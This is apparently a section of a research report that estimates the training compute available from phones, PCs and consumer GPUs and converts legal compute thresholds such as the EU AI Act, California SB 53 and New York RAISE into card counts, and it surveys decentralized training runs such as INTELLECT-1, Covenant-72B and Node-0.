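Phones and laptops far outnumber all the hardware counted so far. Most new ones contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power circuit that runs AI models for jobs such as recognizing speech. Manufacturers advertise NPU speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Very little of this computing power is usable for training, although multiplying TOPS by units sold gives an enormous total.

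### Sales multiplied by TOPS

Manufacturers shipped 1.26 billion smartphones in 2025, according to IDC (2026). IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) forecasts just over 1 billion for 2026, a record fall, because memory chips have become so expensive. Gartner (2025), another market-research firm, projected sales of 77.8 million AI PCs in 2025 and 143 million in 2026, counting any PC with an NPU, including Macs. The 2026 figure is probably too high because it predates the memory shortage. Gartner's earlier forecast of 114 million AI PCs for 2025 (Gartner, 2024) was also too high.

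Apple rates the NPU in its M4 chip at 38 TOPS. Intel claims 50 for its Panther Lake chips. AMD claims 60 for the Ryzen AI 400 series, up from 50 a year earlier according to MySmartPrice's *CES 2026*. Qualcomm (2025) claims 80 for the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme. Apple rated the NPU in the iPhone 15 Pro at 35.

If every phone sold in 2025 and 2026 had 35 TOPS and every AI PC had 50, together they would perform 9.2 × 10^22 operations per second. Treating those operations as FLOP gives 92 million H100-equivalents, about nine times the middle estimate for gaming cards.

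Even if we accept its premise, the sum is wrong, because cheap phones have much slower chips. IDC counts 173 million phones sold for under $100 in 2025.

An old internet forum post made a similar mistake with Arm-based chips. The poster multiplied 27 billion chips a year by 10 billion FLOP/s each and by five years of sales to get 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP/s, slightly more than their total for all graphics cards. Another user replied that most of these chips are in simple embedded devices and run at about 1 billion FLOP/s, and that many have no floating-point hardware. The lower speed alone would cut the total by 90%. The poster's total for graphics cards was also too low, because it assumed annual sales of 12 million, which is closer to the figure for one quarter.

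### From 38 TOPS to 0.4 teraFLOP/s

Training may achieve only a small fraction of a chip's advertised performance, as the M4 generation's Neural Engine shows. In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) used the Neural Engine in an M4 Max desktop to train a 110-million-parameter language model on short children's stories. The run lasted 1,000 steps and took 22 minutes, too short to produce a useful model.

| Measure | Trillion operations per second |
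|---|---|
| Advertised speed, 8-bit integers | 38 |
| Measured peak, 16-bit numbers | about 19 |
| Average while computing a training step | 0.66 |
| Average including the time to update the engine's weights | 0.41 |

The first loss comes from the number format. Apple's figure is for 8-bit integers, but the engine converts them to 16-bit numbers before multiplying, so its real peak is half that. Apple's ratings from different years also aren't comparable. Apple rated the M1 at 11 TOPS, and Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, measured about 12 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits on an M1 Max. The M4's rating is about 3.5 times the M1's, but its measured 16-bit speed is only about 1.6 times as high.

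The larger loss occurs because Apple designed the engine to run trained models. Bryngelson found no operation in it for the backward pass. A programmer can build one from forward operations, but some of them fit badly. Kumaresan left part of the work to the main processor, including calculating the weight gradients and updating the parameters.

The engine also runs programs that have the model's weights built in as fixed values. Training changes those values, so each step at first required recompiling the program, which took 4.2 seconds. Kumaresan cut this to half a second by replacing the weight files directly, but that was still more than a third of each step's time.

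Better software could raise the 0.41 figure, since long chains of operations can keep the engine 94% busy. *ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) describes a package that runs the whole training loop on the engine. The package trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with about 91% accuracy, but at that scale the engine was no faster than the GPU or the main processor. Both systems depend on private Apple software that can change with any update, which makes them a poor basis for a project that has to run on thousands of strangers' machines.

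Memory speed is another limit. According to Blackwood, the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme reads up to 228 gigabytes per second from memory. Its main processor, GPU and NPU share that bandwidth, which is a third of the RTX 5070's. If the NPU runs at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it needs to perform 175 operations on each byte it reads to stay busy, compared with 92 for the RTX 5070.

### What phones have trained

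Phones already train models through federated learning. Each phone trains a copy of a small model on its owner's data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them. The main purpose is privacy, since the data stay on the phone.

In the best-known example, Google engineers reported in 2018 that they had trained the next-word predictor for Google's phone keyboard on 1.5 million phones over four to five days. The model had 1.4 million parameters, and the phones processed 600 million sentences. Assuming ten words per sentence, the training took about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilization could do in about two minutes.

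Memory limits the size of the model a phone can train. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) puts the memory of typical 2025 phones at 4 to 16 GB, and an app can't use all of it. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found that iOS shut down their app when it passed about 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone 17 Pro. At 16 bytes per parameter, 6 GB holds the training state of fewer than 400 million parameters.

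Geyko and colleagues nevertheless adapted a model with 3 billion parameters to individual users' writing. They stored the model at 4 bits per parameter and trained only a small add-on, called an adapter. This method can personalize an existing model but can't train one of that size from scratch.

The phone started at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89 as it heated up. Half of that drop came within about six minutes, and the speed leveled off after a little over half an hour. Pausing to let it cool didn't help, because the pauses took more time than the faster speed saved.

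The adapter calculation takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 86 tokens per second is about 1.5 teraFLOP/s. One H100 at 40% utilization does as much computation as about 260 of these phones.

The iPhone used energy efficiently, at 0.04 joules per token. Per joule, it did roughly three-quarters as much arithmetic as an H100 at 40% utilization. But it drew only about 4 watts, close to the most its case can shed as heat. A full battery was enough for about 1.3 million tokens, which an H100 could process in a minute.

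A charger solves only the battery problem. iOS gave the app no lasting access to the GPU in the background, so the phone had to train with the app open and the screen on. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (2025) adds that operating systems allow background jobs less memory and may interrupt long ones. Android restricts background work less than iOS does.

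Much of the software isn't ready for training either. Geyko and colleagues examined eleven software packages for running or training models and found that only one had a working fast routine for the backward pass through compressed weights. Apple's package, MLX, had a routine for this, but it was faulty and nothing used it. Repairing it made training 1.47 times faster.

### The GPU beside the NPU

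Geyko and colleagues used the iPhone's GPU for that training, not its NPU. The GPU now has its own matrix units. Like most laptops and phones, the iPhone has an integrated GPU, on the same chip as the main processor. Integrated GPUs are much easier to program for training than NPUs.

TOPS ratings for NPUs don't measure GPU performance. Apple lists the same 38 TOPS for every chip in the M4 family, although the M4 Max has four times as many GPU cores as the basic M4.

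The most successful training on Apple computers has used their GPUs. Van der Ouderaa, Baioumy and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Scale Training on Apple Silicon*, trained language models on clusters of 2 to 16 Macs. Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, later linked 24 Mac Studio desktops at Skywalker Sound, a film-sound company that has more than 200 of them. They trained an image model with 113.5 million parameters at 4,568 images per second, about 96% of the combined speed of 24 Macs working separately.

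Sasso and colleagues estimate that 100 idle Macs have about the training capacity of 18 A100s. But they ran the A100s in a format with half the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic, and they acknowledge that switching to 16 bits would help the A100s more than the Macs. An M4 Max reached 15.1 teraFLOP/s in a large 16-bit multiplication. At that rate, 200 such Macs would match about three H100s at peak speed, less than half of one eight-GPU server.

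*Towards Training Private LLMs* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes training a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, on four Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips. The Macs processed 1,210 tokens per second, compared with 1,045 for one H100.

This comparison also overstates the Macs' relative speed. The H100's result works out to about 56 teraFLOP/s, close to its peak in 32-bit arithmetic, so the test probably used 32-bit numbers. At 40% utilization in 16-bit training, an H100 would be about seven times faster than it was in this test. The Macs' advantage was memory, with 512 GB each compared with 80 GB for the H100.

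| Experiment | Hardware | Model | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaresan | M4 Max Neural Engine and main processor | 110 million parameters | 0.41 teraFLOP/s | not reported |
| Geyko and colleagues | iPhone 17 Pro GPU | 3 billion, adapter only | 1.5 teraFLOP/s | 0.04 joules per token |
| Sasso and colleagues | 24 M4 Max GPUs | 113.5 million | 4,568 images per second | not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 M3 Ultra GPUs | 9 billion | about 65 teraFLOP/s | not reported |

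Neither Mac cluster shows what the same machines could do from separate homes. Skywalker's Macs share a 10-gigabit network, which is 500 times as fast as a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Huang and colleagues connected every pair of theirs with at least one cable.

### Computers with a lot of memory

Large-memory Macs and mini PCs are the main exception to the memory problem. AMD's Ryzen AI Max chip, known as Strix Halo, can give its integrated GPU up to 96 GB of memory, according to TokenRing (2025). That is enough for the training state of a model with 6 billion parameters. A Mac with 512 GB could hold the training state of one with 32 billion.

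The European Commission's example model, with 3.8 billion parameters, would fit in the memory of a 128 GB M4 Max, but training it at 15.1 teraFLOP/s would take almost 160 years. Strix Halo's GPU has a theoretical 16-bit peak of about 59 teraFLOP/s, similar to an RTX 5070's training speed, but software rarely gets close to that peak.

Nobody publishes the number of these machines. Apple sells roughly 25 million Macs a year, just under a tenth of the more than 270 million PCs Gartner (2026) counted for 2025. If Macs last five years and one in ten has at least 32 GB of memory, about 12 million Macs with that much memory are in use. One million is probably a high estimate for Strix Halo machines, since the chip is expensive and only launched in 2025.

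The number may grow slowly. IDC expects memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028, which makes large-memory machines harder to afford.

### Generating text instead of training

Small machines are better suited to running models than to training them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well. According to Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of the time. Miahi had 14 Macs in four countries generate the attempts while a single data-center GPU, an Nvidia B200, did the training.

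Each Mac needed enough memory for the model and for every text in progress. The model had 8.3 billion parameters and took up about 8.4 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Macs with an M4 Pro chip worked on 64 texts at once. They could handle 128, but each text then took longer to finish and came from an older version of the model by the time the trainer used it. Memory was the limit on Miahi's own 18 GB laptop, which managed eight texts at once while Miahi kept using it and crashed at sixteen.

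An iPhone app with a 6 GB limit couldn't load that model, though the weights would just fit at 4 bits per parameter, with little room left for texts. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 GB at 8 bits, which rules out nearly every machine except the largest Macs and Strix Halo PCs.

Memory speed matters too, because a computer must reread a model's active weights for each new round of tokens. Local AI Master lists 546 gigabytes per second for the M4 Max and 102 to 136 for Windows laptops with NPUs. A typical AI laptop would therefore generate text at about a quarter of the M4 Max's speed, even if the model fit in its memory.

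Small machines can take over much of the work in reinforcement learning. In Miahi's run, fourteen Macs were enough to keep a data-center GPU fully busy, but the training itself still needed that GPU.

### A discounted total

The estimate for gaming cards counted only those with at least 12 GB of memory. By that standard, iPhones add no training capacity, and few other phones could spare that much memory for an app. A laptop or desktop would need about 32 GB in total to leave 12 GB free for training.

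Gartner's figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to about 264 million AI PCs. Perhaps 150 million of these are Windows machines, after excluding Macs and allowing for forecasts that were too high. If a fifth of those have 32 GB of memory, that is 30 million PCs. For their integrated GPUs, the table uses an assumed sustained speed of twice the iPhone's. For Macs, it scales down the 16 teraFLOP/s that each of Huang's M3 Ultras achieved, because most large-memory Macs have a quarter to half as many GPU cores.

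| Machines with enough memory | Number | Sustained training speed (teraFLOP/s) | Equal to H100s at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows AI PCs | 30 million | 3 | 225,000 |
| Macs | 12 million | 6 | 180,000 |
| Strix Halo PCs | 1 million | 15 | 40,000 |
| Total | 43 million | | about 450,000 |

The number of machines and the speed of the Windows PCs are guesses. The Mac figure may be low, because the GPUs in Apple's newer M5 chips have matrix units, like the GPU in the iPhone 17 Pro. If two million of the Macs sustained 30 teraFLOP/s, the Mac figure would rise to 300,000.

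Phones could add some computing power to a run that trained only very small models. If 200 million phones, roughly as many as Apple sells in a year, each ran at the speed of an iPhone 17 Pro for eight hours a night, they would do as much computing as about 260,000 H100s. This estimate is generous, since most iPhones have slower chips and few owners would leave a training app open on a lit screen all night.

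Without phones, the total is about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 1/500 of the figure obtained by multiplying sales by TOPS. This is about a ninth of what the world's suitable gaming cards could do, and doubling every row would still leave it under a quarter of their capacity.

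## How many consumer cards a legal threshold amounts to

Dividing a legal threshold by the work one graphics card can do gives the number of cards needed to cross it. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 26,000 RTX 4090s running day and night for three months, or about half a million slower cards running only part of the day.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The higher of the EU's two figures is the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The European Commission can change this number as hardware and algorithms improve, but its *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The company can then argue that its model should be exempt because it is less capable than the most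 advanced ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document how it was made, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

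In the United States, the thresholds are in state law. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The revoked 2023 executive order used the same number. California's act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and takes effect a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

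Two proposals would set lower limits. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually cover many start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

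| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | in use, not binding |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | proposal |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | in force |
| Federal bill drafted by Anthropic | 10^25 | proposal |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | from January 1, 2027 |

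A volunteer project that crossed a threshold would have different legal duties in different places. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers still have to publish a basic report on their model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so a volunteer collective could count as a developer, but the state's civil penalties apply only to developers above that revenue level.

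The EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP apply regardless of revenue and cover open-source models too. They include protecting the model's physical infrastructure, which would be hard if that infrastructure were thousands of home PCs.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond California.

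### From FLOP to cards

The European Commission's guidelines accept the hardware-based formula for training compute. Solving it for the number of chips, and adding one more factor for the losses of spread-out training, gives:

cards = C / (s × u × t × e)

Here C is the threshold in FLOP, s is a card's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is utilization, and t is the number of seconds each card works. Finally, e is the efficiency kept when many separate machines share the training, and equals 1 if nothing is lost.

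An RTX 4090 has a peak training speed of 165 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, it does about 5 × 10^13 operations per second, or about 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). With e equal to 1, it takes about 26,000 cards to cross 10^25 FLOP in that time and 260,000 to cross 10^26.

The same calculation for an RTX 3060, at 25 × 10^12 FLOP/s, gives about 170,000 and 1.7 million cards. Both speeds are for 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, half as many cards would be enough.

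The number of cards needed depends as much on utilization as on speed. Erben and colleagues give a utilization range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would require 39,000 RTX 4090s at 20% and 13,000 at 60%. A six-month run needs half as many cards as a three-month one.

Some of the Commission's counting rules also affect how many cards are needed. All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so a project that doubled its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers would reach the threshold with half the cards. Cards with little memory often need to recalculate intermediate results to save space, and those extra operations don't have to be counted. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token, of which only six count. If the 30% utilization includes that extra work, crossing 10^25 takes about 35,000 RTX 4090s.

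The guidelines cover mixed and changing groups of machines. Developers average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, and when the number of machines changes, they calculate each period separately and add up the results. Their estimate must be accurate to within 30%, which the organizers of a volunteer run could probably achieve if they kept good records of which machines took part and for how long.

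Reaching the same totals takes far fewer data-center chips than consumer cards. At 40% utilization, about 3,250 H100s, or roughly 400 of the eight-GPU servers that small firms own, would cross 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

### What spreading a run out costs

The best evidence on e comes from DiLoCo, one of the methods that let nodes take many training steps between exchanges. At each exchange, every node calculates how much its copy of the model has changed from the last shared version. The nodes average these changes and use the average to update the shared version, from which they all resume training.

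Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how much drift between copies harms the final model. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies that exchanged results every 30 steps. They compared each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, with that of a model trained conventionally on the same amount of text.

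With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even small gaps take a lot of compute to close. By the study's fitted curve for ordinary training, lowering loss by 1.1% takes a model about 12% larger. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of size, and closing the 1.1% gap takes about 25% more compute. Closing the 3.9% gap takes about 2.2 times the original compute.

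Epoch AI summarized these results by estimating that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A run on eight nodes would therefore need 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. Going from one to eight is three doublings, so each doubling multiplies the compute needed by about 1.14. Ten thousand nodes is a little over 13 doublings, which gives a factor of 6, or an e of about 0.17.

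Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. The experiments showed the pattern over three doublings, up to eight copies, and it would have to hold for ten more to reach 10,000. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to the same data, combining all their DiLoCo runs, implies a worse result, with a factor of about 1.6 at eight copies and nearly 9 at 10,000.

The penalty could also be much smaller for large models. With four copies, the gap in loss shrank from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.2% at 4 billion. It was 0.3% at 10 billion, so it may have stopped shrinking. However, the researchers predicted the training settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them. They didn't test eight copies at those sizes.

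Training on home PCs would be harder than in the experiments, which ran on Google's data-center chips. Home connections would need gaps between exchanges much longer than 30 steps. Charles and colleagues tried gaps of up to 300 steps and found that longer gaps raised the loss, though less for larger models. A factor of 6 is therefore best treated as a rough allowance.

The next table applies it to a 90-day run at 30% utilization.

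| Threshold (FLOP) | Card | Running day and night | Eight hours a day | Eight hours a day, with sixfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | RTX 4090 | 260 | 780 | 4,700 |
| 10^23 | RTX 3060 | 1,700 | 5,100 | 31,000 |
| 10^24 | RTX 4090 | 2,600 | 7,800 | 47,000 |
| 10^24 | RTX 3060 | 17,000 | 51,000 | 310,000 |
| 10^25 | RTX 4090 | 26,000 | 78,000 | 470,000 |
| 10^25 | RTX 3060 | 170,000 | 510,000 | 3.1 million |
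| 10^26 | RTX 4090 | 260,000 | 780,000 | 4.7 million |
| 10^26 | RTX 3060 | 1.7 million | 5.1 million | 31 million |

The hours include only computing, so time lost to uploads would be extra. The sixfold penalty is too high for the smallest runs and too low for the largest. Under the same rule, which multiplies the penalty by 1.14 each time the number of nodes doubles, it would be about 3 for 260 nodes and 13 for half a million.

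### Crossing a threshold is easier than matching a model

The last column of the table shows how many cards are needed to train a model as good as one trained in a single data center with the threshold amount of compute. The second-to-last column shows the smaller number needed to cross the threshold. The Commission's formula has no equivalent of e because it counts the operations the chips perform, not how much the model improves as a result.

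An inefficient run can therefore cross a threshold and still produce a fairly weak model. If 78,000 RTX 4090s ran eight hours a day for 90 days, they would reach 10^25 FLOP. With a sixfold penalty, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained in a data center with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

Kryś and colleagues note that regulators use compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Spreading out a training run makes the proxy less accurate because the model looks more capable than it is. The EU lets developers argue that their model is less capable than its compute suggests. The definitions in California and New York depend only on the number of operations, so a weak model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still count as a frontier model.

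### Whether the model would fit

The card counts ignore memory, which is a serious problem for the higher thresholds. In DiLoCo, each node holds a complete copy of the model, and an RTX 4090 has enough memory to train a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The largest training sets among the Commission's examples have 36 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold but less than a third of the proposed treaty's limit.

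Newer cards don't change this result much. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, and storing the running averages in 8 bits would let it train a model with about 3.2 billion parameters. Training that model on 36 trillion tokens would take 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

To reach the legal threshold of 10^25 operations with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a project would need 1,100 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many as in the Commission's largest examples. It could get there by repeating the same text, but the model would learn less from each repetition, and most of the operations would be wasted.

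A more sensible run would train a bigger model and split it across many cards. Charles and colleagues used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. By that rule, 10^25 FLOP suits a model with about 290 billion parameters. Its training state would take up 4,600 GB, enough to fill the memory of more than 190 RTX 4090s.

This would reduce the DiLoCo penalty, which depends on the number of copies rather than cards. If each copy took up about 190 cards, 26,000 cards could hold at most about 135 copies. The same extrapolation gives a penalty of 2.6 instead of 6.

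However, when a model is split across cards, those holding neighboring parts have to exchange intermediate results at every step, not just every few hundred steps. Epoch AI gives two reasons why this may still work over the internet. The first is that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passing between them but quadruples the computation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models. The second is that Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralized training, has found a way to make the intermediate results up to 100 times smaller.

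But Epoch AI notes that many of the methods for saving bandwidth are untested at scale or in combination. There is no good estimate yet of e for a 290-billion-parameter model split across home PCs.

### Compared with the stock of cards

In the ideal case, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 26,000 RTX 4090s, which is less than 0.06% of the 44.8 million boards that manufacturers shipped in 2025, or about five hours' worth of shipments. The worst case for that threshold takes 3.1 million RTX 3060s, or 7% of a year's shipments. The world therefore has enough cards for a run of this size, and the harder part is finding enough owners who will join and stay.

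At 10^26 FLOP, the supply of existing cards can become a constraint. With short days and the sixfold penalty, matching a centralized run would take 4.7 million RTX 4090s, slightly more than the estimated 4.6 million Steam machines with 24 GB of graphics memory. It would take 31 million RTX 3060s, equal to about three-quarters of the number of Steam machines with 12 GB. In the ideal case, 260,000 RTX 4090s would be enough. For comparison, Kryś and colleagues report that the volunteer project Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, though they caution that AI training is very different from its protein simulations.

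As cards get faster, it also takes fewer of them to reach a fixed threshold. With RTX 5090s, the number needed for 10^25 FLOP falls from 26,000 to about 20,000. A few thousand fast cards could already reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, if the project can split its model across them.

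## What consumer machines have trained so far

Most large models trained over the ordinary internet were trained on data-center chips in several places, not on gaming cards. The main exception is Node-0, a 2025 project that used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. In three weeks, the GPUs did about as much training as two H100s would have done in that time.

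### The first open collaborations

In 2021, Michael Diskin and colleagues had 40 volunteers train a small language model for Bengali. It had about 18 million parameters, few enough for every volunteer's machine to hold a full copy. The machines exchanged results through Hivemind, a free software library for training over the internet.

The largest distributed model to finish training has 72 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the 2021 project's model. Some newer runs also let anyone join, whereas the 2021 project admitted only approved participants, as *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) points out.

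Researchers then turned to models too big for one volunteer's GPU. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) cites the SWARM method, which spread a 1.3-billion-parameter model across mixed machines with 200-megabit connections and ran at about half the normal speed. Node-0 builds on Hivemind and SWARM.

### Runs on data-center chips

The table below lists the main public runs. For pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, the compute figures come from the formula 6 × N × D. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and guessing scores 25%.

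| Run | Chips | Nodes | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | H100 | up to 14 eight-GPU servers | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (2025) | data-center GPUs | not reported | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | B200 | about 17 servers on average | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Orion-100B (2026) | A100 | 48 single GPUs | 7 × 10^20 | stopped early |
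| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | mixed, including H100 | over 800 | perhaps 4 × 10^22 | slightly better than the model it started from |
| Node-0 (2025) | consumer-grade | over 1,700 GPUs | 1.6 × 10^21 | no test scores reported |

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for distributed training, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run used DiLoCo, so each server trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, before exchanging updates with the others.

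Sending each change as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one cut each exchange to a quarter of its size. A typical exchange still took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and almost eight minutes when they spanned three continents. Utilization was 43% without exchanges and 36% in the worldwide setup. When four of 12 servers dropped out at once, the team restored a saved copy of the model.

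INTELLECT-1 performed roughly as one would expect from a conventional run of that size. In Jaghouar and colleagues' own tests, it scored 37.5% on MMLU after being shown five sample questions. Meta's LLaMA models, trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion.

Consilience did much worse. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* set out a plan to train this 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing, although it had used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. The score may have been low partly because Nous Research left out the usual final phase of training on carefully selected text, which tends to raise test scores. The company treated the run as a proof of feasibility and moved on to other models, which it announced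 in *The Next Phase of Psyche*.

Consilience's nodes exchanged updates at every step but compressed them much as JPEG compresses images. Each node converted its updates into a sum of waves and sent only the positions of the strongest waves and whether each was positive or negative.

Nous Research promised in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* that the network behind Consilience would include both data-center and consumer GPUs. But training a 40-billion-parameter model fills the memory of an eight-GPU H100 server, so no home PC could hold a copy. The company later used the network to refine an existing 36-billion-parameter model, and *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that all 24 nodes were in data centers. The company also trained a second version of that model conventionally, and the distributed version did better on a set of tests.

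Covenant-72B is the strongest of the table's models that were trained from scratch in a distributed run. Anyone could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying computing power, but each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs.

Its nodes exchanged results after every 30 steps. Each node divided its changes into blocks of 4,096, sent only the 64 largest from each block and rounded each to 2 bits. With another 12 bits for each value's position, this came to about 2 GB per exchange instead of 288 GB. The node stored whatever it hadn't sent and added it to the next set of changes. An exchange took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training.

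The chips still ran at only 20% to 25% of their peak speed, based on the number of tokens each node processed in those 20 minutes.

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which got 65.6% after training on almost twice as much text, but it was a few points behind on two tests of everyday reasoning. The MMLU comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because its training ended with a phase on selected text that included instructions, code and mathematics. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives a score of 61.1% for an earlier version. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the finished model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

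Every node in these runs kept a full copy of the model, so the smallest node limited the model's size. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that almost nobody can join a run like Covenant-72B, because a server with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, splits the model across machines instead.

In mid-2026, Macrocosmos divided a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 parts and put each part on three A100s. The 48 GPUs were in five American data centers and trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached in one place. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would have taken seven years.

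Other projects have aimed for more parameters than Covenant-72B. 0G's *DiLoCoX* describes a model with 107 billion parameters that the company trained over 1-gigabit connections in 2025. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* covered a plan for a model about ten times larger. But parameter count is a poor measure of a run's size, as Orion-100B shows. By compute, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest run completed by December 2026.

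### How Node-0 split a model across consumer cards

Training a 7.5-billion-parameter model takes about 120 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, nearly four times the memory of an RTX 5090, so Pluralis Research split the model into stages. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) explains how this worked.

A language model consists of layers that process text one after another, and each stage held some of those layers. A card had to store only its own stage, and several cards held copies of the same stage. A batch of text passed through the stages in order, then the corrections passed through them in reverse.

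The difficulty was sending intermediate results, known as activations, from one stage to the next. In Snewin's example, the model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, and a batch contains about 4,096 tokens. At 4 bytes per number, that is 67 megabytes, or about 540 megabits. Sending that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about five seconds. With 32 layers on 32 different machines, a single forward pass would spend almost three minutes on transfers, and training takes hundreds of thousands of passes. Some connections in Node-0 were as slow as 80 megabits per second.

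Pluralis got around this by changing the model. Describing a point in a room takes three numbers, but two are enough if the point always lies on a sheet of paper whose position everyone knows. Pluralis similarly forced the output of every layer to stay within a small, shared part of the space that 4,096 numbers can describe. A card could then send about a hundredth as much data, and the next card could reconstruct the full output exactly. The transfer took 0.05 seconds instead of five.

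The compression loses no information, but the restriction on the model could make it learn less well. Pluralis reports that, at 8 billion parameters, the restricted model performs similarly to ordinary models. The method also conflicted with a change the team had made to keep training stable, because a rescaling step at the end of each layer moved the output off the "sheet". The team fixed this by giving that step a constant scale.

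Cards with the same stage also had to average their gradients. The gradients for one layer come to about 800 megabytes, which would take 80 seconds to send at 80 megabits per second. Pluralis approximated each large grid of numbers as the product of two much thinner grids, which cut the data to 12.5 megabytes and the sending time to a little over a second.

### Fast cards, slow cards and failed averages

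Separate programs called trainers moved the batches from stage to stage. They measured how quickly each card returned its results and gave more batches to the faster ones. The cards varied widely in speed. According to Snewin, an RTX 3090 would finish a batch in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds, while a T4, a small data-center card from 2018, would need 0.25 to 0.35. If a card went offline, a trainer could send its batch to another card with the same stage.

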